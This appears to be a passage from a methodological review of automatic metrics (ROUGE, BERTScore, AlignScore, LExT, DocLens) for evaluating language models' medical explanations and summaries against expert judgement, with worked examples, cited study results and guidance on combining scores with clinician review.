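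*MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024) included METEOR but not BARTScore or AlignScore. It tested models on 940 exam questions from five health specialties, with two reference explanations per question. METEOR and BERTScore were slightly higher for the older of two GPT-4 versions (METEOR 35.7 against 35.2, BERTScore 54.5 against 54.4), while ROUGE-L was higher for the newer one (24.8 against 23.1). These averages also depend on how often each version chose the right answer, because the researchers set every score to zero when the answer was wrong. The human raters also gave zero for wrong answers, which helps explain why the correlation between scores and ratings was as high as 0.93.

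The choice of cases can also change which metric looks best. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT's explanations of whether social media posts showed signs of depression or stress. For posts that ChatGPT had classified correctly, BARTScore had the highest correlation with rated reliability (0.40), but for posts it had misclassified, BARTScore's correlation was −0.11 and ROUGE-2's was 0.35.

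The closest match to the full set of five comes from discharge summaries, not explanations. *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024) reports four of the five metrics for two models that wrote sections of 250 summaries from radiology reports alone:

| Metric (× 100) | Llama 3 | PRIMERA |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 17.2 | **18.8** |
| BERTScore | 30.0 | **30.4** |
| METEOR | **32.8** | 27.1 |
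| AlignScore | **17.4** | 13.5 |

Longer texts from Llama 3 could explain why ROUGE-L and METEOR ranked the models differently, since METEOR gives most of its weight to recall. The competition's official AlignScore measured agreement with the clinicians' sections, so Llama 3's higher score does not show that it was more faithful to the patient's record.

### LExT, a combined score

Another way to handle conflicting scores is to combine several measures into one number. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) does this with two components, each an average of smaller tests.

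**Plausibility** is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness starts from the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole explanation and the expert's. The program multiplies this by a weight based on medical terms:

weight = (share of the candidate's medical terms that the reference also contains)^0.2

Correctness also includes whether the explanation fits the question. Consistency is higher when the similarity to the expert's explanation varies less across five answers to the same question, or across answers to three rewordings of it.

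Faithfulness here means whether the explanation reflects the model's own reasoning, not whether it agrees with a source. One test removes the keywords that the model named as important and checks whether its response then states that information is missing. Another rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and checks whether the model changes its answer. A third generates questions from the explanation and checks whether they can be answered from it.

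The final score is the harmonic mean of plausibility P and faithfulness F, the same formula as F1:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

Shailya and colleagues tested six small models on QPain, a set of pain-treatment cases, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

| Model | QPain: P | F | LExT | PubMedQA: P | F | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | **0.66** | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
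| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | **0.69** |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Gemma has the highest plausibility on both datasets, but its LExT score on QPain is only slightly more than half of Llama 3's. Lower faithfulness accounts for the entire difference, which the final score alone doesn't show.

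The term weight corrects for a weakness of embeddings, which can give unrelated texts a high similarity. Gibberish about software had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to an expert's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs, but its weighted score was 0 because the two texts shared no medical terms. The weight would not detect a reversed meaning, however. "Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen" contains the same medical terms as the correct sentence, so the weight would not lower its similarity.

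Consistency barely separates the models, because it is 1 minus the variance of similarities between 0 and 1, which is always small. In one example, a model's first answer had a similarity of 0.87, and by the fifth attempt it was writing nonsense with a similarity of 0.32. If the other three attempts had been as good as the first, consistency would still be about 0.95. All six models scored at least 0.96, which lifts every plausibility score by nearly half a point.

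The faithfulness tests can also reward bad behaviour. A model that abandons a correct answer after reading a false explanation scores higher on the rewriting test than one that keeps its answer. Meditron scored well at reporting missing information on QPain partly because it tended to answer "Unknown" by default. The main results include no comparison with expert ratings, so LExT is better used as a set of separate measurements than as a ranking.

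### Patterns of disagreement and what to read

The table below lists common score patterns for single explanations. It assumes that AlignScore checks the explanation against the patient's notes or case description, and that ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore compare it with an expert's explanation. "High" and "low" are relative to explanations of the same kind that clinicians have approved. For example, an evaluator might call a score low if it is below the scores of 90% of the approved explanations, and high if it is above their median.

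| Pattern | Likely causes | What to read by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Low ROUGE, high AlignScore | Faithful rewording, or facts copied from the notes without the expert's reasons | The expert's main reasons, to see whether the candidate gives them in other words |
| High BERTScore, low AlignScore | A reversal or wrong detail in familiar wording, or textbook knowledge that the notes lack | The lowest-scoring sentences beside the notes, especially negations, drugs, doses and sides |
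| High AlignScore or CTC Consistency, low ROUGE recall | Copied or very short text, or a reference that goes far beyond the notes | A list of the points that the explanation has to make |
| High BERTScore, low ROUGE | Sound rewording, or different facts about the same topic | Medical terms and numbers that appear in only one of the two texts |
| High METEOR, low ROUGE F1 | The expert's content plus a lot of extra text | The extra sentences |
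| High BARTScore, low rating from a model judge | Stock definitions and other predictable phrases | Whether the reasons refer to this patient |
| Low BARTScore, other scores high | Rare drug names, unusual wording or one very unlikely wrong word | The words with the lowest probabilities |
| All scores high | A good explanation, one wrong word in a long text, or an error already in the notes and the reference | Doses, negations and conclusions in a random sample |
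| All scores low | Invalid output, a text paired with the wrong case, or a sound explanation that differs from the expert's | The whole explanation |

Before reading anything, the evaluator should rule out technical causes of disagreement. Two scores may differ only because one program cut off the end of the text or someone ran BARTScore in the wrong direction.

One of PaLM 2's explanations in the study by Chen and colleagues shows why the second row matters. A nurse had been vomiting, and the question asked which test would help find the cause of her abnormal blood results. PaLM 2 correctly explained the choice of urine chloride. But it also described her blood count and blood sugar as normal and her urine chloride as low, although the case gives none of these results. It called her blood pH of 7.52 normal too, when it is clearly too high. The explanation could easily get a good BERTScore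 because it names the right test and uses the usual vocabulary. AlignScore should give the invented results low scores, if the evaluator looks at single sentences as well as the average.

A sentence that adds a true fact, such as that vomiting makes the body lose acid, would probably get a low score too, so a person still has to read each flagged sentence.

These patterns apply to single explanations and can disappear in a model's averages. Suppose half of a model's explanations have a ROUGE-L of 0.60 and an AlignScore of 0.20, and the other half have 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are 0.35 and 0.55, which look unremarkable and match none of the explanations. A scatter plot with one point per explanation would show the two groups.

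## Comparing metric scores with expert judgement

A metric can replace part of an expert's review only if its scores agree with expert judgement. Studies of medical text have reported correlations between metric scores and expert judgements from about zero to just over 0.6. Much of this spread comes from how the comparisons were designed, so evaluators should check a study's design before relying on its correlation. Most of the evidence concerns hospital summaries, radiology reports and answers to patients, because few studies have had experts rate explanations.

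### What the experts judge

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, had experts look for errors one detail at a time. A language model had summarized 29 hospital stays of patients with HIV. The researchers marked every condition, drug, procedure and action in the summaries, about 27 per summary. Six clinicians then checked each one against the patient's notes, which they could search. They labelled a detail as correct, incorrect, absent from the notes, or misleading because something important was missing, and they found fault with 18% of the details. From these labels, the researchers calculated an error rate for each of the 245 sentences:

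error rate = details with an error / all marked details

The invented sentence "Metformin was stopped because of an eye infection" has two details, so if only the infection is wrong, the error rate is 0.5.

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, used a rating scale instead. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomized trials, 345 summaries in total. Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary described the trial's participants, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and results:

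- 4: accurate
- 3: vague or slightly inaccurate
- 2: seriously inaccurate, or without critical details
- 1: missing

Rating an explanation on a scale is quicker than labelling its errors, and a scale can capture vagueness, which is hard to count. But error labels show where the problem is, so an evaluator can check whether the expert marked the sentence with the lowest AlignScore.

The wording of a rating scale also determines what a metric has to predict. On this scale, a summary that omits the comparison group gets a lower rating than one that describes it wrongly. AlignScore cannot penalize omissions, so it would have matched these ratings imperfectly even if it had detected every false statement.

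Neither method separates harmless errors from dangerous ones unless the raters also record severity. An explanation with two wrong dates has more errors than one that only changes "stopped" to "started", but the wrong dates may be harmless. The clinicians in the study by Adams and colleagues called an error critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They rated 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the misleading omissions as critical. But the correlations in that study give all errors equal weight, so a metric could score well mainly by finding the minor ones.

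The text that raters see affects which property they judge. Clinicians given only the patient's notes can judge whether an explanation is faithful to them, while those given only an expert's explanation tend to judge how similar the two explanations are. Clinicians given neither have to judge factual correctness from their own medical knowledge. An evaluator testing AlignScore as a check against the notes should therefore give raters the same notes. Hiding the metric's scores and the models' names also helps, as does presenting the explanations in random order.

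The comparison also depends on how the texts were chosen. A random sample shows how a metric performs in ordinary use, but a selection of disputed texts, such as the CT reports that Sharma and colleagues had experts rate, may not.

### How far experts agree with each other

Experts often disagree about the same text. For *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems, each responding to the same 100 patient questions about hospital stays. Three medical students labelled each answer on whether it answered the question, used evidence from the notes, and used sound general medical knowledge.

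On the use of evidence, two students chose the same one of three labels 76.5% of the time. But 83% of all the labels were "yes", so students who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa that allows more than two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.765 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) = 0.22

The students' kappa was 0.22 for evidence, 0.35 for answering the question and 0.16 for general knowledge. Joseph and colleagues report higher values, from 0.47 for the trial's results to 0.80 for its treatment, but they used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread the labels evenly. With that formula, the students' kappa for evidence would be (0.765 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.65. Anyone comparing rater agreement across studies therefore has to check which kappa each one used.

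Disagreement between raters also limits how closely any metric can match their scores. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, studied reports on PET scans, which doctors often use to look for cancer. One physician scored the conclusions that four models wrote for 200 reports, and a second physician scored 20 of these cases. The two physicians' scores correlated at 0.65.

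If both physicians are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about √0.65 = 0.81 with one physician's scores. Averaging both physicians' scores would raise this ceiling to about 0.89. The best metric in the study reached 0.57, which looks better when compared with 0.81 than with 1. However, the ceiling is uncertain because it was estimated from 20 cases.

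### Ranking models and judging single explanations

An instance-level correlation compares metric scores with expert ratings for individual texts, while a system-level correlation compares each model's average score with its average rating. The invented example below shows how much the two correlations can differ. Three models explain the same three cases, and each cell gives the expert's rating from 1 to 5, followed by the metric's score.

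| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 / 0.70 | 4 / 0.80 | 3 / 0.90 | 4 / 0.80 |
| Model B | 4 / 0.60 | 3 / 0.70 | 2 / 0.80 | 3 / 0.70 |
| Model C | 3 / 0.50 | 2 / 0.60 | 1 / 0.70 | 2 / 0.60 |

The averages lie on a straight line, so the system-level correlation is 1, but the correlation across the nine individual explanations is 0. A cut-off of 0.75 would accept Model B's explanation of Case 3, which the expert rated 2, and reject the only explanation rated 5.

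The metric fails as a test of single explanations because its scores rise from Case 1 to Case 3 while the expert ratings fall. This could happen if the notes for Case 3 were long and complicated, and all the models copied from them without interpreting them. Within each case, though, the metric ranks the three models in the same order as the expert ratings. It could help someone choose between several explanations of one case, but it can't identify the cases that the models explained badly.

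*RadEval* found a milder version of this pattern in chest X-ray reports. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors and other errors in 624 generated texts, three for each of 208 reference texts. A good metric's scores should correlate negatively with the number of errors. Across all 624 texts, BERTScore's Kendall correlation with significant errors was −0.03 and ROUGE's was −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. When only versions of the same report were compared, BERTScore's correlation was −0.16 (95% interval −0.26 to −0.06). The radiology metric GREEN did best in both comparisons, at −0.18 and −0.20.

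The correlations varied widely by type of error. SRR-BERT, which compares the findings that each report mentions, had a correlation of −0.51 for significant omissions. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, none of the three top-ranked metrics had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Errors of these kinds, such as naming the wrong kidney, are among those that could do most harm in an explanation.

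Among the plain-language summaries in *FACTPICO*, AlignScore had an average Kendall correlation of 0.24 with the ratings of single summaries. Ignoring ties, this means that it put about 62% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet its averages ranked the three models exactly as the students did:

| Model | Average expert rating (1 to 4) | Average AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
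| Alpaca | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 | 3.00 | 0.61 |

With only three models, random scores would produce the right order one time in six, so this is weak evidence that AlignScore can rank models.

The 28 systems studied by Soni and Demner-Fushman provide a much stronger test. When the metrics compared each answer with one written by a clinician, their Kendall correlations with the students' ranking of how well the systems answered the question were 0.56 for BERTScore, 0.44 for ROUGE-1 and 0.39 for AlignScore. With 28 systems, random scores would give a correlation above 0.26 or below −0.26 only about 5% of the time. BERTScore's 0.56 means that it put about 78% of the 378 possible pairs of systems in the students' order and about 22% in the wrong order, which is a good result for a score that takes little compute. AlignScore measured agreement with the clinician's answer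 here, not with the patient's notes.

Soni and Demner-Fushman also found that the metrics agreed less well with ratings of individual answers. They therefore recommend automatic scores for comparing systems and expert review for uncertain or high-risk answers.

Ranking models takes fewer raters per case than testing a metric on single explanations. When the 28 systems were ranked on answering the question, the ranking from one student's label per answer had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all three students' labels. One rater's quirks largely cancel out over 100 cases, so an evaluator who wants to rank models can have experts rate more cases instead of assigning more raters to each case. Several raters per explanation are more useful for testing a metric on single explanations, because nothing else evens out the raters' differences.

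### Copied text and inflated correlations

Adams and colleagues found fairly good agreement between metric scores and clinicians' verdicts on single sentences. The Pearson correlation was 0.54 for the ordinary version of BARTScore, 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.45 for SummaC, which tests entailment. If scores and verdicts followed a normal distribution, the better of two random sentences would get the higher BARTScore about 68% of the time.

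However, the share of a sentence's words that the model had copied from the notes correlated with the verdicts at 0.46, about as well as the entailment metric did. The model took 95% of its words from the notes, compared with 88% for the clinicians who wrote the original summaries, so most of its mistakes probably occurred where it departed from the notes. A metric could find many of the sentences with mistakes just by flagging words that don't appear in the notes.

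To test this, Adams and colleagues looked at the sentences with the least copying. They also compared the ordinary BARTScore with two versions they trained further on hospital notes and summaries. One of these versions started from a model already trained on clinical text.

| Version of BARTScore | All 245 sentences | Quarter with the least copying |
|---|---|---|
| General, trained on news | 0.54 | 0.30 |
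| Tuned on hospital text | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Trained and tuned on clinical text | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The general version looks best on the full set but worst on the sentences written in the model's own words. Medical explanations also reword the notes, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. But that column covers only a quarter of the set, about 61 sentences, and the 95% intervals are wide, about 0.05 to 0.51 for the general version and 0.20 to 0.62 for the best tuned one.

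Copied text can also be wrong. One summary repeated an earlier note's instruction to rest, although the patient was by then gravely ill. The clinicians called this a critical error, but a metric that rewards copying would probably score it highly. The metrics did worst on misleading omissions, such as stating that a patient walked independently when the notes mention a walker, and best on details that did not appear in the notes.

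Metrics also agreed better with the clinicians when they received only the few most relevant sentences from the notes than when they received as much of the record as they could take. With the longer text, their correlations varied widely, and the lowest was −0.17. BARTScore did better when it scored one sentence at a time (0.52) than when it processed the whole summary at once (0.44). An evaluator with long records should therefore retrieve a short passage for each sentence, but the passage must include any later note that corrects or updates the earlier ones.

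Copying may also explain why AlignScore ranked the three *FACTPICO* models correctly. Alpaca had the highest ratings, and its text was by far the closest to the abstracts, with a ROUGE-L of 0.48, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Llama 2. Simply counting copied words would therefore also have ranked Alpaca first.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 explained more in their own words, and many of their additions were true. For example, GPT-4 described whiplash as an injury caused by a hard jerk of the head, which the abstract had not explained. Such additions can lower AlignScore, but they did not affect the ratings it was compared with, which covered only the trial's key elements and results. This mismatch probably explains part of why the correlation was only 0.24.

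Other additions were false. One Llama 2 summary included the claim that the drug raloxifene can help prevent weak bones from diabetes, but the abstract had only announced a study in rats to test this. At least one of the two students found a false addition in 31.3% of GPT-4's summaries, 38.3% of Llama 2's and 7.0% of Alpaca's. The paper's text describes the 31.3% as a share of all additions, but its results table defines it as a share of summaries, which matches 36 of 115 summaries. Joseph and colleagues did not test whether the metrics could detect these false additions, which would require outside medical evidence.

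### The question the raters answer

A metric can agree with one expert judgement and conflict with another on the same texts. In the study of 28 systems, BERTScore correlated positively with the ranking of how well systems answered the question when it used a clinician's answer as the reference. The correlation was negative when the reference was instead the key sentences from the notes and the patient's question. BLEU's correlation with that second reference was −0.39.

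Many poorly rated answers restated parts of the notes without addressing the patient's question, so they resembled the notes but were little help. This may explain the negative correlations. For the ranking on use of evidence, BLEU scores against the notes instead correlated positively, at 0.31 to 0.44.

Even the rating for evidence was a loose test of faithfulness. An answer counted as using the evidence if the notes supported at least one of its statements and refuted none, so it could still contain several unsupported statements. A high correlation with this rating would therefore not show that a metric can find every unsupported statement in an explanation.

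*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in May 2026) shows that the question put to raters and the language of the answers can both matter. It compares metrics with 16,041 expert ratings of answers to patients' questions. Practising doctors rated the overall quality of the English answers, which were about skin problems and wounds. They could see reference answers by other doctors but were free to disagree with them. One medically trained rater judged whether each Chinese answer agreed with the references. The table gives the average of each metric's Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with these ratings. It gives a range for BERTScore where the result depended on how the metric combined several references.

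| Answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, skin problems | 0.20 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.41 |
| English, general health | 0.16 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.43 |
| English, wounds | 0.15 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.40 |
| Chinese, skin problems | 0.12 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.38 |
| Chinese, general consultations | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Chinese, wounds | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

In English, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best judge on skin problems and general health, while DeepSeek-V3 was best on wounds, where Gemini reached 0.37. BERTScore came close to the judges on general health questions in English. In Chinese, it matched them on skin problems and beat them on general consultations.

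BERTScore suits the Chinese rater's task because both compare an answer with the references. Yim and colleagues suggest that the shorter Chinese answers also helped. Neither reason explains the poor result on wounds, so an evaluator can't assume that BERTScore will work on a new set of Chinese answers. The version of a metric also mattered. On skin problems in Chinese, ROUGE-2 reached 0.38, as high as the best judge, while ROUGE-L reached 0.12.

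Two scoring methods can correlate about equally well with expert ratings and still differ in ways that matter in use. On the general health questions in English, BERTScore and Gemini had almost the same correlation. But when Yim and colleagues compared the systems in pairs, Gemini predicted the experts' verdict (a win, a loss or a tie) 64% of the time, and BERTScore only 29%. Experts who rate on a short scale produce many ties, which a judge using a similar scale probably reproduces more easily than a metric with finely graded scores.

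In another test, the researchers scored one doctor's reference answer about a wound against the other two. GPT-4o's answers, scored against all three references, got higher scores. Their ROUGE-L was 0.45 in English, compared with 0.44 for the doctors, and 0.50 in Chinese, compared with 0.23. The extra reference could explain a small gap. Yet the experts accepted 97.5% of each other's answers, while GPT-4o's human score was 0.86 in English and 0.66 in Chinese. A high similarity score therefore does not show that a model's explanation is as good as a doctor's.

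### More favourable results

The PET study reports one of the best results for an automatic metric. Tie and colleagues trained BARTScore further on their hospital's PET reports, which raised its Spearman correlation with the physician's quality scores from 0.47 to 0.57. The correlation was 0.41 for BERTScore, 0.40 for ROUGE-L and 0.39 for METEOR. The gain from tuning fits the results of Adams and colleagues, because the conclusion of a PET report interprets the scan findings and doesn't just repeat them.

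Several features of the study probably raised these numbers. The four models ranged from old and weak to fairly strong, so a metric could agree with the physician by separating good models from bad ones, even if it could not rank two reports by the same model. The physician also scored overall quality, which includes style. In a separate part of the study, physicians rated their own conclusions 4.75 out of 5 on average and their colleagues' 4.03. A metric tuned on the hospital's own reports may have learned some of its physicians' stylistic habits.

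The best metrics did help Tie and colleagues choose a useful model, PEGASUS, which was the best of those available but still made factual mistakes. Three physicians reviewed its output and found 83% of its conclusions clinically acceptable. For reports the physicians had originally written, however, they rated its conclusions 2.58 out of 3 on average for factual correctness, compared with 2.97 for their own.

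Two newer studies of scan reports also found moderate agreement. In one, *CT-FineBench* (2026), two experts rated the factual accuracy of 100 chest CT reports on a 10-point scale. The study's proposed metric, which is based on detailed questions about each report, had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.52 for the next best metric. One model wrote all 100 reports, so differences between models could not have raised the correlation. However, the developers were testing their own metric, and its lead was smaller on a second set of reports. Both the experts and the metrics used the radiologist's report as the standard, which makes agreement easier than when an explanation adds facts that the reference lacks.

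Simple word-overlap scores agreed fairly well with radiologists' judgement in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray that dentists use. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated at −0.45 to −0.48 with the omissions radiologists recorded, and at −0.32 to −0.36 with incorrect statements. This difference is to be expected from the formulas, since a missing passage removes many matching words at once. Overlap scores may therefore be more useful for finding incomplete reports than wrong ones.

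The correlations can be weaker on other clinical text. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies of language models applied to health records and found only three that compared automatic scores with human evaluation. In one, on clinical summaries, the Spearman correlations with rated correctness were 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BERTScore, less than half the values from the PET study.

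The favourable results suggest that BERTScore with a clinician's reference can help narrow a long list of models that answer the same questions, and that a metric tuned on a hospital's own reports can help pick the best version of a model for that hospital. Accepting or rejecting single explanations requires much closer agreement with experts. Even a metric with a correlation of 0.6 would put only about 70% of random pairs in the same order as the experts, again assuming normal distributions.

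### Sample size and newer models

Some differences between published correlations may be due to chance. In the study by Adams and colleagues, which used 245 sentences, BARTScore's correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.62, and SummaC's correlation of 0.45 has one of about 0.35 to 0.55. The true intervals are probably wider, because sentences from the same summary are not independent. Estimates from smaller studies, such as the one by Chen and colleagues with 30 rated explanations per model, are even less certain.

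How well metrics agree with experts also depends on which models wrote the texts. Adams and colleagues tested a single summarizer that copied heavily, and *FACTPICO* used models from 2023. Newer models copy less and make fewer obvious mistakes, so metrics have fewer easy signs of whether a text is faithful. Expert ratings of newer models' texts also tend to vary less, which lowers correlations even if the metric works as well as before. The *RadEval* radiologists marked a little over 450 significant errors in 624 texts, which may partly explain why even the best metric there had a weak correlation.

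An evaluator who wants to use a metric on a current model's explanations should therefore collect new ratings of that model's output. If the correlation in a random sample of 100 explanations is 0.40, its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55, so the metric could be nearly useless or moderately good. With 300 explanations, the interval narrows to about 0.30 to 0.49. The evaluator should also calculate the correlation separately for the explanations that copy least from the notes and compare it with the correlation for a simple count of copied words, because a metric that does no better than the count adds little.

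## Combining metrics, model judges and expert review

No automatic score agrees with experts closely enough to justify accepting or rejecting an individual explanation. The scores can still reduce how many explanations clinicians have to read. The number of errors missed depends on how the evaluator combines the checks.

### The evaluation in order

1. State the claim to be tested and the result that would count against it. "Model A's explanations contain fewer false statements than model B's" is a claim about averages. "Fewer than 1 in 100 letters to patients contains a harmful error" is a claim about single texts, and testing it takes many more expert verdicts.
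2. Choose the source and the references. Decide at this point how to treat true additions, because the decision is hard to make fairly once the scores are known.
3. Run every metric on a few texts with known faults. This finds cut-off endings, swapped inputs and lost decimal points before they affect the results.
4. Compute coverage and consistency separately. Coverage compares the explanation with the reference or a list of required points, and consistency compares each of its sentences with the source.
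5. Split the explanations into claims and label each one as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Check the unmentioned ones against medical literature, as MedScore and PlainQAFact do.
6. Send clinicians every flagged explanation and a random sample of the others, mixed together so that they can't tell which are which.
7. Estimate the error rate from both groups and publish it with the settings.

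If clinicians read only flagged explanations, the evaluator learns how many flags were right but nothing about the errors that every check missed. The random sample in step 6 can expose some of those errors, so it is worth including even though most of the explanations in it will be fine.

Someone also has to read the flagged texts before reporting them as errors. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, had a Mistral model score 103 summaries of data that patients had entered in an app. Some summaries scored low on completeness, which could have meant that clinical information was missing. The researchers read them and found that the main fault was omitting the patient's name after the first sentence. The model also gave one summary a lower score because it included a date without the year.

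### How shared tasks average their scores

Research competitions, known as shared tasks, have to turn many scores into one ranking. Discharge Me! (2024) asked teams to write sections of discharge summaries, and PerAnsSumm (2025) asked for summaries of answers from a health forum. BioLaySumm asks for plain-language summaries of biomedical articles. It drew 53 teams in 2024 (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task*).

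| Competition | Relevance | Factuality | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge Me! 2024 | BLEU-4, ROUGE-1, -2 and -L, BERTScore | AlignScore, METEOR, MEDCON | Average of all eight scores |
| BioLaySumm 2024 | ROUGE-1, -2 and -L, BERTScore | AlignScore, SummaC | Rescaled scores, averaged by group; readability is a third group |
| PerAnsSumm 2025 | ROUGE-1, -2 and -L, BERTScore, METEOR, BLEU | AlignScore, SummaC | Average of each group, then of the two groups |

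Damm and colleagues, whose team won Discharge Me!, grouped three of its metrics as measures of factuality. Two of these are doubtful as such, since METEOR counts shared words and MEDCON counts shared medical concepts. The third, AlignScore, made up one-eighth of the total score, so a fall from 0.30 to 0 on it would have lowered a team's total by less than 0.04.

Damm and colleagues had several models write each text and tried five rules for choosing between them. The winning rule went down a list of models, best first, and took the first text of 100 to 180 words. It scored 0.332, compared with 0.311 for the best rule based on automatic quality scores. The team preferred short texts because long ones often ended in repetition or invented content, so the length rule may have removed some real errors, but its AlignScore was slightly lower than that of the best rule based on quality scores.

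PerAnsSumm gave factuality half the weight in its ranking of summaries, but relevance affected the ranking more because it varied more between teams. *Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, 2025) reports results in which relevance varied by about 22 points and factuality by about 12. The team with the highest factuality average came 11th of 23 overall, and the team in second place overall was 13th on factuality.

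Raters also scored 15 summaries from each of the five leading teams. The team with the highest factuality average got the lowest consistency rating (3.93), and the two with the lowest factuality averages got the highest (4.53 and 4.67). Fifteen summaries per team are too few for a firm conclusion, but these ratings don't support reading the "factuality" column literally. *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025* (Agustoslu, 2025), a paper by one entrant, describes AlignScore in this competition as a comparison with the reference, which is the human-written summary. If so, the column measures agreement with that summary.

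The choice of weights can determine whether a change counts as progress, as Agustoslu's own experiments show. When a larger model picked out the key points before a smaller one wrote the summary, AlignScore rose from 0.32 to 0.36, but ROUGE-1 fell from 0.26 to 0.21 and BERTScore fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

BioLaySumm rescales each metric before averaging, which removes the problem of unequal ranges:

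rescaled score = (score − lowest entry) / (highest entry − lowest entry)

The result then depends on who else takes part. Suppose ROUGE-1 runs from 0.30 to 0.50 across all teams and AlignScore from 0.40 to 0.80. Team A scores 0.40 on ROUGE-1 and 0.64 on AlignScore, which rescale to 0.50 and 0.60, an average of 0.55. Team B scores 0.44 and 0.52, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30, an average of 0.50. If another team enters with a ROUGE-1 within the existing range and an AlignScore of 0, Team A's average rises to 0.65 and Team B's to 0.675. Team B overtakes Team A even though both teams' explanations are unchanged.

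Automatic rankings are provisional. BioASQ's organizers warn on the 2026 results page for *Task 14b*, a competition in biomedical question answering, that good ROUGE results do not always mean good manual scores.

### Minimum requirements in place of an average

The scores below, for three models, are invented. Model A writes in the expert's style but often contradicts the notes, Model B rewords the notes correctly, and Model C copies a few lines from them.

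| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| METEOR | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| AlignScore against the notes | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Average of all four | **0.72** | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Average of similarity (first three) and AlignScore | 0.58 | **0.75** | 0.65 |
| Similarity at least 0.50 and AlignScore at least 0.70 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

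The plain average puts Model A first because three of the four scores measure much the same thing. Averaging by group puts Model B first, but it also places Model C's copied lines above Model A, and a high enough similarity score could still make up for a low AlignScore. Setting a minimum for each dimension prevents a model from making up for contradictions with similarity or for missing content with copying.

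The values 0.50 and 0.70 are arbitrary here. An evaluator should set them using the scores of explanations that clinicians have approved, and fix them before scoring the models. A long text with a single reversal can still meet a minimum average, so the evaluator also needs another rule, such as rejecting any explanation in which a clinician confirms a harmful contradiction.

### Claim-based checks: DocLens and TBFact

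Coverage and consistency scores are easier to act on when they refer to particular claims. An early design of this kind for medicine is DocLens, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DOCLENS*. GPT-4 splits the texts into claims, and a judge model decides which text supports which claim. Claim recall and claim precision compare the candidate's claims with the reference's in the usual way. Two further scores cover citations:

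- citation recall = candidate sentences that their cited passages fully support / all candidate sentences
- citation precision = citations that contribute to that support / all citations

Suppose a candidate explanation states that metformin was stopped after eGFR fell to 24, and cites three lines of the notes: the eGFR values, the decision to stop the drug, and the patient's weight. The first two lines together support the sentence, so citation recall is 1. Citation precision is 2/3 because the patient's weight adds no support. Adding a true claim about lactic acidosis would lower claim precision if the reference lacks it, which is why Xie and colleagues treat claim precision as a measure of conciseness.

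In a test on clinical notes generated from conversations between doctors and patients, claim recall for the assessment and plan had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with experts' completeness scores, compared with −0.39 for ROUGE-L recall. The contrast is exaggerated because the experts saw only pairs of notes that the two metrics had ranked differently. The experts also judged what share of the reference's claims each note supported, which is the same quantity that claim recall estimates.

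The choice of judge model made a large difference. In a similar test on the same section, claim recall had a correlation of 0.70 when GPT-4 was the judge and 0.34 when a small Mistral model was. In one case, Mistral accepted the claim that an examination of the abdomen showed "no masses or tenderness", although the note mentioned only the absence of tenderness.

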